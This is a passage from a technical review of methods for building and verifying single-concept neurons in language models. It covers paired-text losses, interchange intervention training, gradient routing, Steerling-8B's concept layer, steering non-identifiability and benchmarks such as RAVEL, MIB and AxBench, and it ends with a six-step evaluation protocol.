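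L_count has a worse problem with two-valued concepts. One neuron could encode both sentiment and tense by taking the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for negative-present, negative-past, positive-present and positive-past. A later layer could still work out both concepts from its value. Only this neuron would change in any pair, so the count would never exceed one. Separate neurons would give a count of two when sentiment and tense both change, so L_count is lower for the polysemantic neuron. Joshi and colleagues avoid this in their counting argument by assuming that concepts combine linearly, but a network's neurons need not combine them that way. L_assigned rules out the polysemantic neuron because it requires a sentiment neuron to stay the same when only tense changes.

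A transformer computes separate activations for every token, so we also have to choose where in the text to compare them. At the edited word, a neuron that detects "nice" should change when the word becomes "rude". It makes more sense to compare activations at a later token, such as the full stop, or to average them over the tokens after the edit.

### What researchers have tried

No published work appears to test either loss on a language model's neurons, though several projects have tried parts of the idea.

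The closest use of real text pairs is in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, which trains a second network to imitate the model it is meant to explain. One version uses CEBaB's edited restaurant reviews to tie each concept to a chosen part of the second network's hidden representation, leaving the original model's neurons unchanged.

*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026) changes the prediction target instead. When the next word is "placed", its loss also rewards synonyms that fit the context, such as "positioned" and "attached". The resulting models agree better with human judgements of sentence similarity, but the loss does not determine which neurons represent which meaning.

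Other projects give individual units specific roles without using pairs. *TopK Language Models* (2025) builds sparse activations, like those of a TopK SAE, into the language model itself. Some neurons then each respond selectively to one concept, and amplifying such a neuron can steer a story towards its concept. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) fixes the positions of a few concepts in an autoencoder's representation during training, using labels for less than 0.1% of the examples per concept.

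Shani (2026) surveys such work in *From Found to Designed* and concludes that researchers still mostly look for concepts after training instead of building them in. The approaches have no shared benchmark, so the results below come from very different tests.

### Interchange intervention training

A neuron that changes only with sentiment may still have no influence on the output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, train that influence directly. Their method, interchange intervention training (IIT), works as follows:

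1. Write a small program that solves the task through named intermediate variables.
2. Assign each variable a set of neurons.
3. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. Copy the assigned neurons' activations from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same swap in the program.
5. Update the network so that its output matches the program's.

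Their smallest example is a network that computes "A and B" with two neurons, the first assigned to A and the second to B. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the first neuron computes 0.45A + 0.05B and the second computes 0.05A + 0.5B. The network outputs "true" if their sum is above 1, which gives the right result for all four inputs. Suppose the base input has A false and B true, and the source input has A true and B false. Copying the first neuron's value from the source into the base gives 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false". Copying A in the program makes both variables true, so the program outputs "true".

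The network fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps. A single training update corrects all six failures, but the first neuron still has a weight of 0.05 on B. Passing every swap therefore shows that the neuron can perform its role in the computation, but it doesn't show that the neuron responds to only one concept.

In the first full experiment, each image contained four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. Geiger and colleagues divided an early layer of an image network into quadrants and assigned one quadrant to each digit. The test images had digits in positions where they had not appeared during training.

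| Training | Correct answers | Correct after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 20.6% |
| Predicting each digit from its quadrant | 0% | 20.5% |
| Extra images with swapped digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| IIT and digit prediction | 96.0% | 96.6% |

The second row matters most for single-concept neurons because it shows that training each quadrant to reveal its digit did not help the network use that information correctly on new combinations. But IIT's success also depended on copying activations between different quadrants, which exposes the later layers to digits in new positions. Without those copies, accuracy was 0.09%.

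In a second task, a network had to follow written commands in a grid world. Geiger and colleagues divided a 75-number representation into three blocks of 25, one each for the target's size, colour and shape. IIT raised accuracy on new combinations involving size from 42% to 66%, but accuracy with IIT on new directions of movement was only 0.3%.

The third task used BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one artificial sentence entails or contradicts another. IIT brought ordinary accuracy and accuracy after swaps close to 100% when the variable was in the middle or later layers. Training on extra examples also gave perfect answers, but the network failed most swaps. Correct answers alone therefore do not show that the concept is where the developer intended.

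Each of these tasks has a short program that gives the right answer after any swap, but ordinary text has no such program. The method also assigns each concept a block of neurons, and a rotation within a block would not affect the swaps if later layers reversed it. Each block would have to contain just one neuron for the method to produce single-concept neurons.

### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to control where a network learns something by restricting which parts each example can update. The network processes every example normally, but when training works backwards from the error to adjust the weights, a mask multiplies the gradients in chosen places, usually by 0 or 1. If the mask is 0 for every neuron in a layer except one, the weights below that layer can learn from the example only through that neuron.

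In a test on handwritten digits, they trained an autoencoder with a 32-number code. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the code and 5–9 to the other, and added a penalty on large activations. To check whether the second half also held information about 0–4, they trained a separate decoder on that half alone. It could rebuild the digits 5–9, but for 0–4 it produced nearly the same blurred image every time.

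They then trained a 303-million-parameter transformer on web text. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradients in layers 6–18 for every coordinate of the residual stream except the first. After training, the first coordinate was most strongly associated with "California", followed by other forms of the word and then by Oregon, Colorado and Texas. Increasing that coordinate steered the model towards text about California.

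This is good evidence that a developer can choose in advance where a language model represents a concept, using only a simple rule about tokens. Cloud and colleagues welcome the spread to related words because it means the labels need not be complete. But the spread has a drawback for monosemantic neurons. The coordinate may represent California, western states, or American places in general, and the rule gives the developer no way to choose among these. The rule also did not stop other texts from using the first coordinate for something else. Pairs of texts that differ only in whether they say California or Oregon could separate California from the broader concepts, if the loss required the coordinate to change between them.

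### Contrastive groups of neurons

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, do train neurons on pairs, though of images. Their method builds on forward-forward training, in which each layer has its own objective and no error signal passes back from later layers. It adds a small three-layer network to the output of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions:

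1. Give each broad category, such as dogs, its own group of neurons.
2. Form positive pairs by adding the CLIP representations of two images from the same category, and negative pairs by adding those of two images from different categories.
3. In each layer, compute G, the mean squared activation of the group.
4. Train the layer to make G high for positive pairs and low for negative ones, with the loss −log σ(G_pos − θ_pos) − log σ(θ_neg − G_neg), where σ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1 and the two θs are thresholds.

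To test the neurons, Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini describe what the 20 images that most activated each neuron had in common. Two language models then judged whether the description fitted each image. They judged that it did in about 83% of cases, averaged over 430 neurons. In the examples Tang and colleagues show, first-layer neurons respond to objects such as eggnog, and third-layer neurons respond to backgrounds such as water.

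This is weak evidence that the neurons are monosemantic. Tang and colleagues tested only neurons whose top images already resembled each other, and they scored each description on the same images that had produced it. A neuron that responds strongly to eggnog and moderately to bicycles would pass this test. They also made no comparison with an SAE. The loss rewards high or low activity in a whole group of neurons and does not require any single neuron to stay fixed when a property does.

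Tang and colleagues also used the algorithm to train image classifiers from scratch. These reached 75.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.9% on CIFAR-100, while networks trained in the usual way reached 87.9% and 65.9%. The best earlier forward-forward method in their comparison reached 74.9% and 48.7%, so the contrastive groups probably did not cause the gap.

### Steerling-8B

The largest attempt to build named concepts into a language model is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. The results all come from Guide Labs itself, in its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), and a longer technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

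Guide Labs first had to label the training data. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, about 14 million of them distinct. Guide Labs grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, then removed incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. The remaining clusters, together with small fixed lists for tone, demographic references and alignment, gave 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the whole training set, some 11 billion passages.

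People who saw a concept's most typical words rated its automatic name 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. This supports the automatic names, though the comparison covered only 34 concepts. The labels on individual passages are less certain. A language model rated their relevance 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present.

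Steerling's concept units are not ordinary neurons. They belong to an extra layer between the transformer and its output, and the neurons inside the transformer may be as polysemantic as in any other model. The extra layer divides the transformer's final vector h into three parts:

h = k₁K₁ + … + k_nK_n + û + ε.

Here kᵢ is the estimated probability that known concept i is present, and Kᵢ is its learned direction. The vector û is a similar sum over about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns without being given them, and ε is the remainder. Because the output step is linear, concept i's contribution to a token's score is exactly kᵢ times the dot product of Kᵢ with the token's vector.

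Training combines four losses:

1. The language modelling loss. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in blanked-out tokens.
2. A concept loss, which compares the units with the labels. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model first computes the probability that the concept appears at least once. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.
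3. A reconstruction loss, which trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the labelled concepts leave out.
4. An independence loss, which penalises correlations between the named part and the unnamed part.

The remainder ε is defined as h minus the other two parts, so the three always add up to h. In normal use, the concept layer therefore divides up the predictions without changing them. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design with no remainder, in which all information had to pass through the concepts. Guide Labs restored the remainder because leaving it out reduced capability too much. To keep it small, training randomly drops parts of it. Training also sometimes replaces the estimated concepts with the labelled ones, which makes the estimates less likely to carry other information.

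On average, the concepts, named and unnamed, account for 88% of the total size of the contributions to a token's score. The named units detect their concepts well, scoring a text with the concept higher than one without it about 96% of the time. A language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens that its direction favours most, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5.

Guide Labs measures disentanglement with the independence loss, which is 0 if the named and unnamed parts are uncorrelated. It rose sharply late in the main training run and ended at 1.91. A second, shorter run with a revised loss reduced it to 1.55. In smaller models, the independence loss generally fell as training compute increased. But it does not compare one named concept with another. If most legal texts are formal, the unit for formality could respond to legal vocabulary and still predict the formality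 label well.

### What Steerling's concepts cost and control

Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, all trained with at least twice as much computation, average 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% (LLaMA2 7B) to 67.3% (OLMo 2 7B). These models also differ in their training data, so the gap does not measure how much the concept layer lowers the score.

Guide Labs made a better comparison by training small models on the same data with and without the layer. It reports that the layer lowers performance by a small amount that stays the same as models scale up. One reason is that the same concept library takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling. However, the largest of these experiments used about 0.4% of Steerling's training compute, so the estimate for 8 billion parameters is an extrapolation.

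A forum post with the same title as the release post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training units to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the units have no causal effect on its decisions. The exact arithmetic only partly addresses this objection, because a concept's term does contribute to the score but may contain more than the concept's name describes. Guide Labs give the example of a unit called "sports" that also carries information about gender.

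Steering tests support part of the objection. After the main training run, Guide Labs added concept directions to the hidden state while the model generated text. About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength tested. For the second run, Guide Labs therefore added two losses to short phases of training. One trains each concept's unit to respond when its direction is added, and the other trains the model to produce words typical of the concept.

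| Method | Concept present (0–2) | Text quality (0–2) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt, before the second run | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the second run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the second run | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

In a shorter test that isolated the steering phases, these phases improved all three scores and left five ordinary benchmarks almost unchanged. A named direction in the model was therefore not enough for reliable control, but training for control helped.

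### Too few neurons and no preferred axes

Steerling's library alone has more than eight times as many concepts as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 has coordinates in its final representation. Giving every concept its own neuron would also be wasteful in a way that superposition avoids, because a neuron for a concept that occurs in one text in a thousand would be idle the rest of the time.

Making the layers wider can help. In small artificial tasks with known concepts, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that more neurons per layer made networks more monosemantic but required more compute. An option that needs less compute is to reserve neurons for a few important concepts, perhaps 50, and let each of the other neurons represent several concepts. L_assigned allows this because it requires the unreserved neurons not to respond to the 50 listed concepts but lets them mix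 all others.

Even with enough neurons, next-token prediction does little to align each concept with a single neuron. The same toy experiments show that small changes in training can produce this alignment. Networks that started with negative biases (constants added to each neuron's input) all became highly monosemantic and performed slightly better. A negative bias can filter out weak signals from other concepts. With a bias of −0.3, a stray input of 0.2 leaves the neuron at zero, while a real input of 1 still gives 0.7. This worked without a loss of performance when few concepts were present at a time, which is plausible for text, but it does not let the developer choose which neuron represents which concept, as a pair loss could.

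### Copies elsewhere in the network

Suppose L_assigned works perfectly in layer 10, and only neuron 1 changes when "nice" becomes "rude". The model may still carry sentiment past that layer in the residual stream, or retrieve it later by attending to the word itself. Neuron 1 would then detect sentiment cleanly, but the model would not need it. The penalty cannot be applied to every layer, because the earliest layers have to represent the different words in the two texts.

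A remedy based on IIT could use the same pairs. The model would process the "nice" text with neuron 1's value copied from the "rude" text, and be trained to continue as it would after "rude". If another part of the model still indicates that the staff were nice, the continuation will be wrong, and the loss will push the model to rely on neuron 1 instead. The swap would therefore control the neuron's effect on the output, while L_assigned would control what it responds to. The target would be the model's own output for the "rude" text, so nobody would have to write a program for the task.

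This combination is untested at scale and could be hard to satisfy. A review's sentiment affects many later words in different ways, and one neuron's activation may not carry enough information to control them all. A small block of neurons might be a more realistic target, but the factors within the block would remain unseparated.

### Loss of capability

The evidence on capability is surprisingly encouraging. Geiger and colleagues' networks generalised better with IIT than without it, and Steerling's small-scale comparisons suggest a modest loss of capability. But neither restricts a language model's ordinary neurons to one concept each, and that restriction could interfere with useful computations. A developer would have to raise λ gradually, measure the next-token loss on ordinary text, and check whether each neuron carries a single concept.

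Mislabelled pairs could do more damage than the restriction itself. If a label lists only sentiment as the difference between "The room is most agreeable" and "The room is super gross", L_assigned penalises the formality neuron for responding to a real change in formality. With enough such pairs, the model either becomes worse at recognising formality or moves the information to neurons the loss does not cover.

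## How can one check that a unit carries a single concept?

People usually name a neuron, an SAE latent or a learned direction after the texts that activate it most. The name can fit all of those texts and still be incomplete. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that is active for every tiger but also for every car. Someone searching for a tiger unit would accept it, but "tiger" would be a poor description of it.

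A high correlation between a unit and a concept does not show that the unit carries that concept. If positive reviews tend to be formal, a unit for formality will correlate with sentiment. Some good matches are also due to chance. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested image models and found that even an untrained sparse autoencoder matched human labels better when it had more latents.

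### Three tests

Text pairs that differ in one concept allow a more direct check. A unit that carries only sentiment should pass three tests:

1. It changes when only sentiment changes.
2. It stays the same when any other concept changes and sentiment does not.
3. Changing the unit changes the sentiment of the model's output and nothing else.

Suppose a unit's activation is 0.8 × sentiment + 0.6 × formality, where each concept is either 1 or −1.

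| Review | Sentiment | Formality | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, formal | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Positive, casual | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Negative, formal | −1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Negative, casual | −1 | −1 | −1.4 |

The unit's activation is above zero for every positive review and below zero for every negative one, so it detects sentiment perfectly. If half the reviews are positive, 90% of the positive ones are formal, and 90% of the negative ones are casual, the activation's correlation with sentiment is 0.96. An MCC computed on these reviews would be just as misleading.

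The unit passes the first test, because changing only sentiment changes its activation by 1.6. But changing only formality changes the activation by 1.2, three-quarters as much, so the unit clearly fails the second test. This failure is hard to see in ordinary reviews, because few of them are positive and casual or negative and formal.

The third test is separate from the other two. Menon and colleagues' adjective latent tracked adjectives closely but had no effect on the output. Conversely, a neuron in Geiger and colleagues' small network passed every swap while still responding slightly to the wrong variable.

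Nobody can test every other concept, so passing the second test rules out only the concepts that the pairs cover. Reporting the largest side effect is better than reporting the average, because an average over 26 other concepts could hide a strong response to one of them.

A single latent cannot isolate every concept. Zhang and colleagues proved that one latent of an ordinary (ReLU) SAE can separate a concept from everything else only if a flat boundary can. Suppose texts lie along a line from casual to formal, and the concept is "moderately formal". A latent that is active for all moderately formal texts must also be active for the very formal ones or the casual ones. Two latents with opposite directions could isolate the concept together, since only moderately formal texts would activate both.

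### Different directions with the same effect

Even a perfect result on the third test does not single out one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) explain why in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a steering vector v to a layer's activations with strength α changes the model's output scores by approximately αJv, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) describes how small changes in the activations affect the scores. If a direction v₀ has no effect (Jv₀ = 0), then v and v + v₀ change the output equally. For example, if the later layers use only the first of two coordinates, then adding (1, 0), (1, 1) or (1, −3) produces the same text.

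The experiments covered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, the steering vector v was the difference-of-means vector from 50 pairs of contrastive prompts. The experiments then compared steering with v alone to steering with v plus a random perpendicular direction, using 100 new prompts and automatic classifiers for the traits.

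The difference between the two, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 threshold under which researchers usually treat values as negligible. Venkatesh and Kurapath also computed a second vector for each trait, the direction in which the activations varied most. Its cosine similarity with the first ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d stayed below 0.27. They conclude that one cannot tell from behaviour alone which direction represents a trait.

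The mathematical argument is sound, but the experiments are weaker evidence than they appear from these numbers. The random directions were not chosen to have no effect, and adding one as long as v moved the next-token scores by 54–105% as much as v did. The outputs therefore differed, even though the trait scores were similar. A small d could also mean that neither vector changed the trait much. In one test, d was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifiers, but more noise should normally lower d, because d is the difference divided by the standard deviation.

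This is consistent with the guarantees based on sparse changes, because those use more information. Venkatesh and Kurapath call two vectors equivalent if they have the same effect on the output, whereas Joshi and colleagues' SSAE must reconstruct the differences between paired texts' activations. If a change in sentiment moves the activations by (1, 1), suitable pairs identify that direction and rule out (1, 0) and (1, −3), although all three steer equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath call for structural constraints but did not test sparsity.

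Their argument means that successful steering cannot confirm that a set of pairs met the SSAE's assumptions, because a wrong direction could steer just as well if the later layers do not respond to the error.

### Swapping one attribute of a city

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark that measures both halves of the third test. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. To test a proposed feature for "continent", they run Llama2-7B on "Paris is in the continent of" but replace the feature's value with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The benchmark then gives two scores:

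- The *cause* score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute correctly, here from "Europe" to "Asia".
- The *isolation* score is the share that leave other attributes alone. After the same swap, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

The overall score is the average of the two. The test uses either entities or prompt templates that were absent from training.

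| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole representation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Selected neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS trained for isolation as well | 60.1% | 65.6% |

DAS leaves the model unchanged and learns a set of directions that have the desired effect when swapped. Training it on the cause score alone did not isolate the concept, since swapping its "continent" feature also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Adding an isolation loss raised the overall score by 3.6 points for new entities and 8.3 for new prompts.

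The average can mislead because a swap that changes nothing would still score about 50%, since it leaves every other attribute alone. The SAE scored slightly below that, possibly in part because its imperfect reconstruction can alter answers even without a swap. The best method used about 4% of the representation's dimensions for each attribute, so its result applies to blocks of coordinates, not single units.

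Some failures may reflect the model, not the method. None of the five supervised methods could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, extend this kind of test to other tasks. In its causal-variable track, a method has to locate an intermediate quantity in a model's activations, such as whether to carry a 1 in an addition. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the expected answer, and the benchmark keeps one test set private so that nobody can tune a method on it. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report these scores for the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B:

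| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Carried 1 | Position of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 | 65 | 91 |
| Selected neurons | 80 | 59 | 64 | 58 | 73 |
| Selected SAE latents | 72 | 57 | 57 | 55 | 65 |
| Whole vector | 62 | 53 | 57 | 45 | 68 |

SAE latents scored lower on all five quantities than neurons (the ordinary coordinates of a layer's vector), even though SAEs are meant to find better units.

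Two newer versions of DAS with nonlinear training raised the scores for continent, country and language to 89, 78–79 and 79. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear method can learn to compute a variable itself, so it may find one that the model does not use. Higher scores are therefore not always better evidence about the model.

### Images that differ in one attribute

Klotz and colleagues tested SAE latents on edited images. They used an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs in which one object disappears from a scene. They first matched each attribute to up to three latents on ordinary labelled images. They then used the edited pairs to check whether those latents switched on when the attribute appeared and off when it disappeared.

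If the latents for "spotted" switch on in a net 30% of pairs, and those for "solid" switch off in a net 20%, the score is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. An untrained SAE scored close to zero on this measure, whereas an existing measure of monosemanticity barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones or random activations.

A model can match human labels well on ordinary images and still score poorly on edited ones. For TopK SAEs trained on birds, the match with human labels improved up to 2,048 latents, but the score on edited pairs peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Larger SAEs apparently had more latents that happened to correlate with an attribute.

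People rejected 36% of the 2,504 object-removal pairs that had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object remained. The benchmark changes the input, not the latent, so it does not cover the third test.

### SAEs and simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with simpler methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. The detection test includes difficult negatives, in which a word related to the concept has a different sense. In the steering test, a language model gives each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0.

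Difference-of-means vectors were among the best methods for detection. Prompting was best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive on either test, although the simpler methods had the advantage of using labelled examples of each concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, show that poor labels explain part of the gap between SAE steering and other methods. They matched SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts and kept only the best matches. On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but less well than prompting. Because they selected the latents this way, the result does not show that a typical latent steers well.

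AxBench also has no isolation score. If a latent for baseball made every text more casual, its score would not drop as long as the text stayed fluent and relevant.

### A protocol

A full check applies the three tests to the target concept and to the concepts most easily confused with it. Researchers should decide how large a side effect they will accept before they see the final scores. Each of the following steps catches a different false positive:

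1. *Use unseen pairs.* Choose the unit on one set of pairs and test it on another with new words and sentence patterns. This catches units that fit the first set by chance or respond only to particular words. The second set should not be too small, since a side effect that occurs in 10% of pairs has a 4% chance of being absent from 30 pairs.

2. *Break up correlated concepts.* Include pairs in which sentiment changes without formality, and formality without sentiment. This catches blends like the one in the example. In a study of how a small code model represents Python, Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, compares "for" at the start of a loop with "for" in comments, strings and names, to exclude neurons that merely detect the word. Such matching is hard. For all eight constructs checked, the two sets of prompts differed in their surrounding code by more than the planned limit.

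3. *Repeat the training with several seeds.* Find the corresponding unit in each run and test it again. This catches units that owe their good result to one lucky run. Agreement between runs does not replace the three tests.

4. *Compare with random units.* Run the same search on an untrained SAE of the same size, and compare each intervention with a random one of equal strength. This catches matches that come from searching many units, and effects that any disturbance would cause. In Wilam's final checkpoint, removing the neurons most associated with a construct raised the prediction loss by a median of 0.40 more than removing equally many random neurons.

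5. *Train a supervised probe.* Its accuracy shows how much information about the concept is available. This catches units that beat their rivals but capture only part of the concept, like the SSAE's unit for refusal. The same probe should also run on an untrained model. In Wilam's study, it reached a median accuracy of 0.80 on the neurons of an untrained network, so that level of accuracy would not show that the model had learned the concept.

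6. *Change the domain.* Repeat the tests on another kind of text, such as emails instead of restaurant reviews. This catches units whose apparent meaning depends on the dataset, a problem that Jørgensen and Hansen note from earlier work on neurons. Even within Python, changing the mix of surrounding code altered Wilam's measurements by a median of 2.34 times as much as drawing new prompts from the same mix.
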